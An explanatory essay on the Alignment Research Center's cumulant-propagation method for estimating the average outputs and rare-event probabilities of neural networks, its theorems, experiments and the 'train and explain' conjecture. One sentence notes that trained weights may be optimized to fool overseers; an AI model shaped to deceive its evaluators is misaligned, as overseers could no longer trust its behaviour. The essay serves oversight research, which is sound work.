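Width helps here. Each unit's total input is a sum of n terms with random weights, so the central limit theorem suggests that its distribution is close to normal, and closer in wider networks. Its cumulants above the second order should then be close to 0. For networks with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved limits on how large the cumulants of the total inputs typically are:

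| Cumulant | Typical size at width n | At n = 256, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one unit | Does not shrink | 1 |
| Covariance of two units | 1/√n | 0.06 |
| Any third-order cumulant | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth-order, with two units twice each | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth-order, with four different units | 1/n^1.5 | 0.0002 |

In a general circuit, nothing limits the size of the cumulants that truncation drops. In these networks, the randomness of the weights does.

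To pass the cumulants through an activation function, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. For a standard normal z, any two of these polynomials are uncorrelated, so cutting the sum off at a given degree gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. The weight of the kth polynomial is 1/k! times the average of the product of the function and that polynomial. The algorithm expands the function separately for each unit, using the unit's estimated mean and variance.

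Suppose two total inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. Their Hermite expansions give

Cov(ReLU(Zᵢ), ReLU(Zⱼ)) = c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

At width 256, a typical c is about 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156, the second is 0.0003 and the third is about 0.0000001, so the first term alone gives 98 percent of the answer. At width 10,000, where c is about 0.01, the first term gives 99.7 percent.

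Wu and colleagues derived a more general formula for cumulants of any order. Each term takes some number of copies of each variable, divides the copies into groups that link all the variables together, and multiplies the cumulants of the groups by Hermite coefficients. The formula has finitely many terms for a polynomial activation function but infinitely many for ReLU. The algorithm keeps a limited set of terms, chosen by how fast they shrink as the network widens.

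Other researchers had already propagated means and covariances through networks. Wu and colleagues trace this work back at least to Frey and Hinton (1999), who gave formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other functions of a normal input. Gast and Roth (2018) propagated means and variances, and Wright and colleagues (2024) derived the covariance formula above in a general form. Kuang and Lin (2026) calculate the covariances between different units exactly instead of truncating the formula. This should make little difference in a wide random network, as the figures for c = 1/16 suggest. Fischer and colleagues (2022) explained how to propagate higher cumulants with Hermite expansions, but they implemented the method and analyzed its error only up to covariances. Wu and colleagues give an explicit algorithm for every order and prove how its error depends on width.

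### Why repeated variables cause trouble

The covariance formula also gives the variance of ReLU(Zᵢ) if we pair the unit with itself and set c = 1. The terms are then 0.25, 0.080, 0.007, 0.002 and so on, and they add up to 0.341, so the first term alone is 27 percent too low. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error, because c is a variance here, and variances don't shrink with width.

This error affects the means in the next layer. If a unit's total input is normal with mean 0, the average of its ReLU is proportional to the input's standard deviation, so a variance that is 27 percent too low makes the average 14 percent too low. The errors don't cancel because every unit's average is too low. Keeping more terms would reduce the error, but with any fixed cutoff some of it would remain at every width.

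The solution for repeated variables is to take Hermite expansions of powers of the activation function as well as of the function itself. The average of ReLU(z)² for a standard normal z is exactly 1/2, and the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. One integral replaces the whole infinite series. Higher orders work in a similar way. For example, if X and Y are the activations of two different units,

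κ(X, X, Y) = κ(X², Y) − 2κ(X)κ(X, Y)

The cumulants on the right no longer repeat a variable, although one of them contains a square. Wu and colleagues call these "power cumulants". The algorithm calculates them first and then converts them into ordinary cumulants.

Odd values of K need another repair. At K = 1, the algorithm tracks only means, but the average of ReLU(Z) also depends on the variance of Z. Using a variance of 1 in the first hidden layer, where the true variance is about 2, gives an average of 0.40 instead of 0.56. The repaired algorithm also tracks the sum of the variances across each layer (the trace of the covariance matrix). It doesn't need the individual variances, because each unit in the next layer combines all n units with random weights, so the differences between their variances mostly average out.

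At K = 3, the corresponding number is a sum of fourth-order cumulants in which units appear in pairs. As the table shows, these cumulants are about 1/n in size, so leaving them out would make the error larger than the intended 1/n^1.5 or so. A network of width 256 has 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants, but the algorithm only has to track this one total. The random weights have the same distribution in every direction, so the rest of the information in the cumulants contributes little after the next multiplication.

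To check that both repairs matter, Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm without them on ReLU networks with four hidden layers. The mean squared error stayed about the same at every width. With the repairs, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^K once the networks were wide enough. The unrepaired algorithm tracks cumulants up to the same order, but truncation makes some of them wrong, as it did in the z⁶ example.

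### What the theorems prove

The paper has two main theorems. Both say that an estimator exists whose mean squared error is at most a constant times ε², and they differ in how long it takes. They hold under these conditions:

- The number of hidden layers stays fixed as the width n grows.
- The activation functions are fixed polynomials.
- The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.
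- The error is an average over the random weights, for each output separately.
- The target ε can shrink as n grows, but not faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The bound describes what happens as n becomes large, and the theorems don't give the value of the constant.

The estimator takes time at most proportional to n²/ε², which matches sampling (Theorem 5.1). If ε² is also at most about 1/n², the time falls to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling (Theorem 5.2).

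The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is no larger than the target mean squared error, ε². If n is 1,000 and the target is about one in a million, or 1/n², then K is 2, which corresponds to covariance propagation. Ignoring constants, covariance propagation takes n³ steps, or a billion, while sampling takes n⁴, or a trillion.

K has to be a whole number, so a target only slightly smaller than 1/n² requires K = 3. The basic algorithm then takes about n⁴ steps and loses nearly all of its advantage over sampling. Theorem 5.2 avoids this with a "factorized" version that gives the same estimates. It stores three matrices whose columns combine to give the third-order cumulants, rather than storing every cumulant, and multiplies these matrices by the weights, which takes about n³ steps. But every layer adds 6n columns to each matrix, so the running time grows with the square of the depth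 rather than in proportion to it.

This is a controlled approximation by the usual definition, because we know the rate at which the error shrinks and can choose K in advance to get the rate we want. But the guarantee is weaker than a Taylor remainder, which gives a number. If we know only that the error is at most a constant times 1/n², and the constant could be 10 or 10 million, we know little about the error at n = 256. ARC accepts that the theory gives no guarantee at any particular width.

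ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorems also don't cover the networks in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to nearly any activation function used in practice. They have shown that the same error rate would follow if two conditions held. First, the true cumulants must shrink with width as they do for polynomials. Second, the Hermite coefficients must be well behaved, and cutting off the activation formula must cause no more error than expected. Polynomials meet both conditions. For ReLU, one difficulty is that some Hermite coefficients grow without limit as a unit's variance approaches 0, so a proof would have to show that very small variances are rare enough.

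### From the average to a single network

By Markov's inequality, at most 1 percent of random networks can have a squared error above 100 times the mean. If the mean squared error for some output is one millionth, then at most 1 percent of networks can have an error above 0.01 on that output.

This applies to one output at a time. With 256 outputs, we can allow each a failure rate of 1/25,600, so that the rates add up to 1 percent. At least 99 percent of networks then have a squared error below 25,600 times the mean on every output. In the same example, that is an error of 0.16.

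The paper's supplement also proves bounds on the averages of the fourth, sixth and all higher even powers of the error. If the average fourth power is three times the square of the mean squared error, as it is for a normal distribution with mean 0, then at most 0.03 percent of networks can have a squared error above 100 times the mean. The bounds also imply that the share of networks with an error above any fixed size, such as 0.01, falls faster than any power of 1/n as the width grows. The constants in these bounds are also unknown.

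These limits apply to networks drawn at random. A network selected for a property related to the estimator's errors could easily be one of the exceptions.

### Experiments at realistic widths

Since the theorems don't give the constants, only experiments can show how wide a network has to be. Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using K from 1 to 4. They used five random seeds for each setting and measured the error over all the outputs. To estimate the true averages, they ran 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) through the networks, which leaves an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the output's variance.

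They compared methods by counting arithmetic operations. By their counts, mean propagation (K = 1) takes about as many operations as running two inputs through the network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, covariance propagation takes about as many as running 700 inputs.

At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. The comparison also holds for a less naive form of sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

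Depth matters because the errors build up from layer to layer. With one hidden layer, the algorithm is exact, since the total inputs are truly normal. For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most

c_K (L/n)^K

where c_K depends only on K. In their experiments, the error did grow roughly in proportion to L^K in deep networks. The error of sampling, measured in the same way, doesn't grow with depth at all.

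We can use this formula to check whether the results are consistent. Going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies (L/n)⁴ by 256. The compute needed by the factorized algorithm also grows about four times as much as that needed for sampling, so sampling can use four times as many inputs for the same compute. Together, these reduce the algorithm's advantage by a factor of about 1,000, which is roughly the whole advantage it had with two layers. For four hidden layers, the same calculation gives a reduction by a factor of 32, leaving an advantage of about 30, which is within the measured range.

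The formula also suggests that width matters only relative to depth, because doubling both leaves L/n unchanged and doesn't improve the conjectured bound. According to ARC, it is an open problem whether any method of this kind can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. ARC and AIcrowd, a host of online competitions, have since teamed up to run the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve these algorithms for random MLPs.

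The algorithm also performs poorly at small widths, especially in deep networks, and raising K can make its estimates worse. Under the conjectured formula, going from K to K + 1 multiplies the bound by L/n times the ratio of c_{K+1} to c_K. With eight hidden layers, this lowers the bound if the ratio is below 32 at width 256, or below 2 at width 16.

The results were similar for two other activation functions, tanh and a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU. For tanh, the researchers had to add a random constant to each unit's total input, because otherwise every output would average exactly 0 by symmetry.

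The operation counts in these experiments favour the algorithm in two ways. Many joint cumulants are equal, because the order of the variables doesn't matter, and the counts leave out the program's repeated work on the equal ones. The counts also don't reflect how inefficiently the program runs many of its operations. In actual running time, the algorithm still beats sampling with two hidden layers, but it generally does less well than it does by operation count, and ARC says that it is often slower than sampling. Better programming could probably fix much of this.

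Five seeds are enough to show the trend in the average error, since each network has up to 256 outputs, but too few to show how bad the worst 1 percent of networks are. For those, we have only the general limits from Markov's inequality and the higher powers of the error.

### Rare events

If an event has probability p, the typical error from N samples is about 1/√(Np) times p. When p is 1/N, this is as large as p itself, so guessing 0 does about as well. When p is 100 times smaller than that, the typical error is ten times p. Nearly every set of samples then gives an estimate of 0, and the occasional set that contains the event gives an estimate 100 times too high.

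To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if a unit's total input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the function's average is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results by the size of the true probability. At K = 3, the algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 samples.

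For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times below the limit for sampling, the algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent, while sampling would have a typical error of about 1,000 percent. The algorithm was more accurate than every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the limit, or about 1 in 57 million. For small enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing 0.

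The other methods help explain cumulant propagation's advantage. One used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each total input, then assumed a normal distribution. It beat plain sampling on the rarest events. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better still. Cumulant propagation beat both, so it must have calculated the third cumulants more accurately than sampling could with the same amount of computation.

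Third cumulants matter so much here because a slight asymmetry has a large effect on the tail of a distribution. A normal variable has a 0.135 percent chance of being more than three standard deviations above its mean. If the variable has variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, the first correction from the Hermite expansion raises this to 0.194 percent, an increase of 44 percent. At five standard deviations, the normal probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the same correction adds about twice that, 5.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the third cumulant is −0.1 instead, the estimate becomes an impossible negative probability, −3.1 × 10⁻⁷.

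So the corrections become unreliable far enough into the tail, even when the distribution is very close to normal. A small mean squared error also does little to ensure accurate estimates there. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is 0, the squared error is only 10⁻¹², but the estimate implies that the event is impossible. The theorems bound absolute errors, so the evidence that the algorithm handles rare events well comes from this experiment, not the proofs.

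### A wider network or a higher order

The theorems fix K and let the width grow. Refinement goes the other way, since we have one particular network and keep adding cumulants. A series can be controlled as its small parameter shrinks and still fail to settle as we add terms. Such a series is called asymptotic, and Leonhard Euler studied a classic example:

1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …

The coefficient of xⁿ in the series is (−1)ⁿ n!. For small positive x, the series approximates the average of 1/(1 + xt), where t is exponentially distributed with mean 1. If we stop the series at any point, the error is provably no larger than the first term we left out.

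At x = 0.1, the true average is 0.91563. The first four terms give 0.914, and the bound on the error is 0.0024. Each new term is n/10 times the one before, so the terms shrink until about n = 10, where they are 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, and then grow. They reach 0.024 by n = 20, and by n = 25 they are larger than the whole answer. The best guaranteed error is therefore about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, and adding terms beyond that point makes the approximation worse.

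A smaller x makes the series much more useful. At x = 0.01, the sum of the first four terms has an error below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the terms keep shrinking until n = 100. With a fixed number of terms, the error goes to 0 as x does, but the full series still diverges for every x above 0.

Wu and colleagues compare their formula for activation functions to an Edgeworth expansion, an asymptotic series that corrects the central limit theorem. For example, the sum of 25 independent waiting times is roughly normal, so it should fall below its average about half the time. The first Edgeworth correction accounts for the asymmetry of the waiting times and raises this to 52.66 percent, which matches the true value to two decimal places. The corrections involve powers of 1/√n, where n is the number of terms in the sum. With a fixed number of corrections, the approximation becomes more accurate as n grows,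 but adding more corrections at a fixed n may not improve it.

For activation functions that aren't polynomials, they expect the formula cut off at any fixed K to become accurate as the width n grows, but they haven't proved this for ReLU. They don't expect the full, infinite formula to converge at a fixed width. Even for polynomials, the theorems don't show whether it does, because they require K to stay below some constant as n increases.

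For polynomial activation functions, though, there is always an order at which the estimate becomes exact, as order 4 was for z⁶. If four hidden layers each square their total inputs, order 8 is enough. But a network of width 256 has about 5 × 10¹⁴ different eighth-order cumulants, too many to compute in practice. At the orders we can compute, the error could still rise before it falls.

We can't determine from the conjectured bound c_K (L/n)^K whether the estimates converge for a particular network, because nobody knows how fast c_K grows. If c_K grows no faster than 10^K, for example, the bound goes to 0 in any network more than ten times as wide as it is deep. If c_K grows like K!, the bound behaves like Euler's series. With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, it would shrink until K is about 32 and then grow, but at width 16 it would start to grow after K = 2. Even while the bound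 grows, the actual errors could be much smaller.

The experiments don't show which of these possibilities is true either. In some narrow networks the error rose as K went from 1 to 4, but the terms of a convergent series can also rise at first. For example, the terms 4^K/K! are 4, 8, 10.7 and 10.7 for K = 1 to 4, and then they shrink towards 0. Testing much higher orders would take a very long time, because each additional order multiplies the running time by about n.

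Wu and colleagues leave open whether any method of this kind can match sampling on narrow networks, where the width stays fixed as the target error goes to 0. With sampling, quadrupling the number of samples halves the typical error at any width. But the theory of cumulant propagation doesn't establish whether, for example, raising K from 3 to 4 would make the estimate for a network of width 64 more accurate.

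## Whether the guarantee extends to trained networks

Wu and colleagues proved their error rate for networks with independent random weights. The networks people use also start with random weights, but training then adjusts all the weights together to reduce a loss, a score for how badly the network does its task.

The proof requires independent weights. Each cumulant of a unit's total input is a sum of many terms, each the product of several weights and a cumulant from the previous layer. Random weights give the terms random signs, so most of the sum cancels, and more completely in wider networks. This is why truncation causes so little error in wide networks with random weights. Training can produce weights that give most of the terms the same sign. The sum can then be large at any width, and the theorems no longer limit the error.

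### Weights that make a dropped cumulant large

Take 23 independent standard normal inputs and the 253 products zᵢzⱼ of two different inputs. A layer of squaring units can supply these products, because zᵢzⱼ is a quarter of the difference between (zᵢ + zⱼ)² and (zᵢ − zⱼ)². The next unit adds them up with weights of equal size:

S = (sum of sᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs) / √253

where each sᵢⱼ is +1 or −1. The network outputs S³, and we want its average.

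Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two of them are uncorrelated, so S has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the signs are. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances sets the third cumulant of S to 0 and so returns 0. The true average equals the actual third cumulant, which comes entirely from triangles (sets of three inputs i, j and k). The product of zᵢzⱼ, zⱼzₖ and zᵢzₖ is zᵢ²zⱼ²zₖ², which averages 1, so each of the 1,771 triangles contributes 6sᵢⱼsⱼₖsᵢₖ/253^1.5.

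| Inputs | Products | Typical error with random signs | Error with all signs positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 253 | 0.06 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.007 | 2.79 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.0002 | 2.82 |

With random signs, about half the triangles are negative, and the error shrinks as the layer gets wider. With all signs positive, the error grows slightly with width. Very few of the 2²⁵³ sign patterns give a large third cumulant, so they barely affect results averaged over random patterns, but training can lead to them. If a larger average lowers the loss, training can increase the number of positive triangles by flipping any sign that belongs to more negative triangles than positive ones. Even if only two thirds of the triangles end up positive, the error is 0.88, about 14 times what random signs typically give.

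The error is larger for rare events. With many inputs and all signs positive, S exceeds 3 about 2.2 percent of the time. A normal variable with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 only 0.135 percent of the time, so the normal estimate is too low by a factor of 16.

Tracking third cumulants would fix this example, but other weights can cause an error in the fourth cumulant. Suppose 32 inputs are divided into two groups of 16, and only the 256 products that take one input from each group are used. There are no triangles, so the third cumulant of S is 0 for every choice of signs. If all the signs are positive, the fourth cumulant is 6 and the average of S⁴ is 9. An estimator that stops at third cumulants returns 3. Random signs would give a fourth cumulant of about 0.7 on average.

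The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects training to make specific higher-order cumulants much more important than they are in a random network. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work at all for networks with one very wide hidden layer and arbitrary output weights, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones.

### Training on the estimate

Wu and colleagues tried their algorithm on a network during training. Its estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent (repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that lowers the loss) can use the estimated loss instead of a sampled one. The task was distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. Wu and colleagues compared this "mechanistic distillation" with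 ordinary distillation by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss from random inputs, and gave both methods a similar amount of computation per step.

Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient. The researchers suggest that this may be because their guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones. Another possible reason is that the algorithm is already weak in narrow networks with random weights. The experiment used widths 8 and 16, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also an undemanding test of training, because the teacher's weights stayed random throughout.

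Fischer and colleagues had earlier trained small networks in a similar way, including on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They described the inputs in each class by a separate set of cumulants. Both experiments show that gradient descent on such an estimate can produce a working network, but neither experiment establishes a limit on how far the estimate can drift from the true loss during training.

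### A conjectured bound for trained networks

The matching sampling principle has a version for trained networks, which the Alignment Research Center calls "train and explain". A training algorithm starts from a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces a network. An explaining algorithm gets the same seed, so it can follow every step of training, and it writes an explanation of the result. The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm, some explaining algorithm gives

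average over c and s of (G − E[M])² ≤ ε² × average over c and s of Var(M)

for every ε above 0. Here s is the seed, c is a randomly chosen question about the network, and M is the network's output on a random input x. E[M] and Var(M) are over x, as before. G sees the weights, the explanation, the question and ε, and may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs. The explaining algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. G must also be mechanistic.

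The random question prevents G from copying the answer out of the explanation. An explanation can't list the answers to all 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, so it has to contain something about how the network works.

An example from the same post shows what an explanation should contain and what it should leave to the estimator, G. A circuit has 100 input bits, and simple reasoning gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 possible patterns. The explanation should identify which bits matter. There is no further reason for the 49 percent, so G has to check the patterns itself. If G has time to check only 512 of them, it assumes the rest average 0.5, which leaves a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 from sampling 512 random inputs.

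ARC's argument for having the explaining algorithm watch training, even though G already has the finished weights, comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. ARC says that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

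Training can also select a network that is unusual by chance, for example by trying a huge number of random networks and keeping the one with the most unusual average output. The Alignment Research Center concedes that no short explanation could prove that this network is unusual. Someone who watched the search could only assert it, and G would have to accept the assertion without verifying it. The center accepts this because the inequality limits the average error over seeds whether or not G can verify the explanations it receives. It considered requiring explanations that G can verify, but that would multiply G's running time by the number of parameters in the network.

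### Why a proof would count as control

A proof of the conjecture would bound the error on average over training runs and questions. This would improve on the theorems for random networks in one respect, because they leave the constant in the error unknown, while here the only unknown constants are in the running times. If M is always 0 or 1, choosing ε = 0.01 keeps the mean squared error at or below 0.000025, so at most 1 percent of the combinations of seed and question could have an error above 0.05. We could calculate this bound before training and choose a smaller ε if it was too loose.

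The conjecture also fixes the estimator before the training algorithm, so it has to hold even for training that exploits the estimator's weaknesses. In the example with 253 products, the explanation would have to show that training had lined up the triangles.

But the bound is still an average, and it only guarantees that G does as well as sampling. If a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, guaranteeing a typical error of 10⁻¹⁸ requires an ε of about 10⁻⁹, which allows G as much time as 10¹⁸ runs of the network. To estimate such rare catastrophes, ARC needs an estimator that does far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, as trained ones have. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do this, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

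### Structure and randomness

To adapt cumulant propagation to partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. The averaging argument would then apply to the random part. They take the idea from Terence Tao's work on the dichotomy between structure and randomness, in which mathematicians split an object into a part they can describe and a remainder that behaves like noise.

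Suppose training gives each input in the 23-input network a hidden sign tᵢ and sets sᵢⱼ = tᵢtⱼ. Every triangle then has sign tᵢ²tⱼ²tₖ² = +1, so the third cumulant is 2.64, just as when all the signs were positive. But if 12 of the hidden signs are positive and 11 are negative, then 121 of the weights are positive and 132 are negative, and a simple count of these signs shows nothing unusual. An explanation could list the 23 hidden signs, which determine all 253 weights.

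If noise reverses each weight with a probability of 10 percent, the structured part of each weight shrinks to 0.8tᵢtⱼ, and the rest is random. The average sign of a triangle is then 0.8³, or 0.512, so an estimator given the hidden signs and the noise level predicts a third cumulant of 1.35. This prediction is typically off by about 0.2, while an estimator that drops the third cumulant would be off by about 1.35.

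The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after every step of training, so that the current weights always look like a typical draw from the distribution it describes. Such an explanation is a compressed description of the weights, as the 23 signs were. In ARC's outline, an estimator would check that the explanation reconstructs the network, then apply to the explanation a method that works for anything too random to compress further. This assumes that anything that could mislead the method would also allow the explanation to be compressed further. According to the post, it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could always find the compression as quickly as training finds the weights.

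ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If a network begins by applying one to its own weights, the result could have a simple structure even though the weights look random, and a compressed description of the weights would miss that structure.

The most detailed attempt so far is for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and training changes only the second. The Alignment Research Center approximates such a network, before its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs and includes the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The polynomial's cumulants are then sums over ways of linking copies of these coefficients. In the example with 23 inputs, the coefficients are the signs sᵢⱼ (divided by √253), and the sum for the third cumulant runs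 over triangles. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to compute the sums by brute force. For hidden layers that are merely large, the center reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

### Very small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough that we might expect to understand them completely. The researchers spent most of their time on recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. These networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list drawn from a standard normal distribution. The quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy.

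| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest network's answer depends on whether a₀x₀ or a₁x₁ is larger, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which region of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In the regions around the line x₀ = x₁, where mistakes are possible, the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹. The network is therefore wrong only in a thin wedge beside the line, and this wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate and took only a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of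 lists to be as accurate.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 parameters, the researchers limited the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. This was not enough for the network with 432 parameters, so they tried to work out what the individual units compute. One unit approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, or 0 if none of those numbers is positive. Other units combine such maxima to exclude a different number. The researchers used these features to design by hand a larger network that is 99 percent accurate.

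The researchers still couldn't estimate the accuracy of the trained network. Their analysis covers 5 of its 16 hidden units, and most of the other 11 have denser connections that are harder to interpret. Their descriptions of those 5 units are approximate, and they haven't accounted for the approximation error, which matters more as the units become more complex. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has posed the problem as a public challenge.

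A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests scoring a method by adding enough noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds, as in the conjecture, would be a better test but would take more compute.

These results don't refute the conjecture, because the researchers analysed finished weights by hand, whereas the conjecture allows an algorithm to follow the training. Recurrent networks are also harder than the MLPs in the theorems even before training, because reusing the same weights lets complicated structure arise by chance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no method for random recurrent networks in 2025 and thought that finding one might be major progress on the whole problem. Still, a network with 432 parameters is tiny, and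 ARC says in its announcement of the estimation contest for random MLPs that estimating the behaviour of trained networks from their internals is difficult "even for tiny models".

### Earlier work on trained models

ARC began working on trained models before it proved its theorems about random ones. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024; not the Wu who led the 2026 paper) studied a network trained to output the largest of k whole numbers. He wanted to estimate its "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the correct answer when all the numbers are different. He found it confusing to separate the estimator from the argument about the network, and treated them as one object. This makes it hard to state a guarantee, because an average-case bound needs a fixed estimator that applies to many networks.

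Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton later estimated how often small language models produce rare outputs. According to the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, the tests used transformers (the standard design for language models) with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling, although other approaches did better still. Sampling is easy to beat when outputs are very rare, but this comparison is the closest any of this work has come to a real language model. The team then turned to theory for simpler networks, including random MLPs.

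### Objections to the conjecture

Wu and colleagues call the conjecture "bold" because it implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each program's strategy. They defend it by arguing that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. This is plausible if the estimator can identify which checks are worth making. In the circuit with 100 input bits, success depended on knowing that only 10 of them mattered.

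A critic could also object that no failure would count against the conjecture. When an independence assumption is false, ARC replies that some further argument would have corrected it, and we can always suppose that nobody has found that argument yet. The conjecture's time limits make it more testable than this suggests. To refute it, it would be enough to prove, for one architecture and one training algorithm, that no explanation found within the allowed time lets any mechanistic estimator match sampling. But "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so anyone attempting the proof would first have to settle what the word excludes.

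Worked examples also provide little evidence. The problems on which ARC reports matching sampling involve random instances, such as random logical formulas and random matrices. ARC says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem with structure that someone has to point out to the estimator. The researcher who wrote this thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

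The conjecture also assumes that we can generate random inputs from a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would allow the estimator to use samples to model the inputs, but not to model the network, because training has optimized the network's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized the outside world to do so. In the simplest case, the inputs are normal with a known variance but an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from T samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. The expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does for ordinary sampling, but with a smaller constant. More computation wouldn't reduce the part of the error that comes from having only T samples, however well we understood the network.

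## Checking an estimate with proofs and with sampling

Nobody has proved a bound on the error of heuristic estimates for trained networks, so a bound for a particular network has to come from outside the heuristic argument. Either a proof or random sampling can provide one.

### Intervals that only narrow

The simplest proofs about networks use interval arithmetic. We start with the range of each input and work out a range for every unit, one layer at a time. A weighted sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their low ends and inputs with negative weights are at their high ends, and highest in the opposite case. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with 0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes this method as the fastest and loosest of the main ones.

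A network might have two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each uniform between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), whose sum is the output. Interval arithmetic puts each difference between −1 and 1, so it puts each hidden unit between 0 and 1, and the output and its average between 0 and 2. The output equals |x₁ − x₂|, which never exceeds 1 and averages 1/3. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic allows both hidden units to equal 1 at once, although one of them is always 0. *InTAct* (2025) gives a shorter example, in which x lies between 0 and 1 and interval arithmetic puts x − x anywhere from −1 to 1.

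We can narrow the interval by cutting each input's range into equal parts, bounding the output in each resulting cell, and averaging the bounds.

| Parts per input | Cells | Proven interval for the average (ends rounded outwards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 to 0.625 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.218 to 0.469 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.3255 to 0.3412 |

Each interval lies inside the one before, and we never have to withdraw any of them. If a later calculation gave a wider interval, we could keep the narrower one, since both contain the true value.

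A heuristic estimate takes much less computation here. Treating x₁ − x₂ as normal with its correct variance of 1/6 gives an average of 0.326, which is off by about 0.008. The proof needs 16,384 cells to guarantee an error that small. With 100 inputs, just cutting each range in half would produce 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

Depth also widens the intervals. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees. After eight layers the values are back where they started, so if they began between −1 and 1, they end there too. But interval arithmetic widens the range by a factor of √2 at every layer and gives a final range of −16 to 16. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that intervals can grow exponentially with depth in this way even when the true range doesn't grow.

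Better methods track how units depend on the inputs. DeepPoly, for example, bounds each unit by linear formulas, so that x − x cancels. Another method, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of those formulas by gradient descent, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds.

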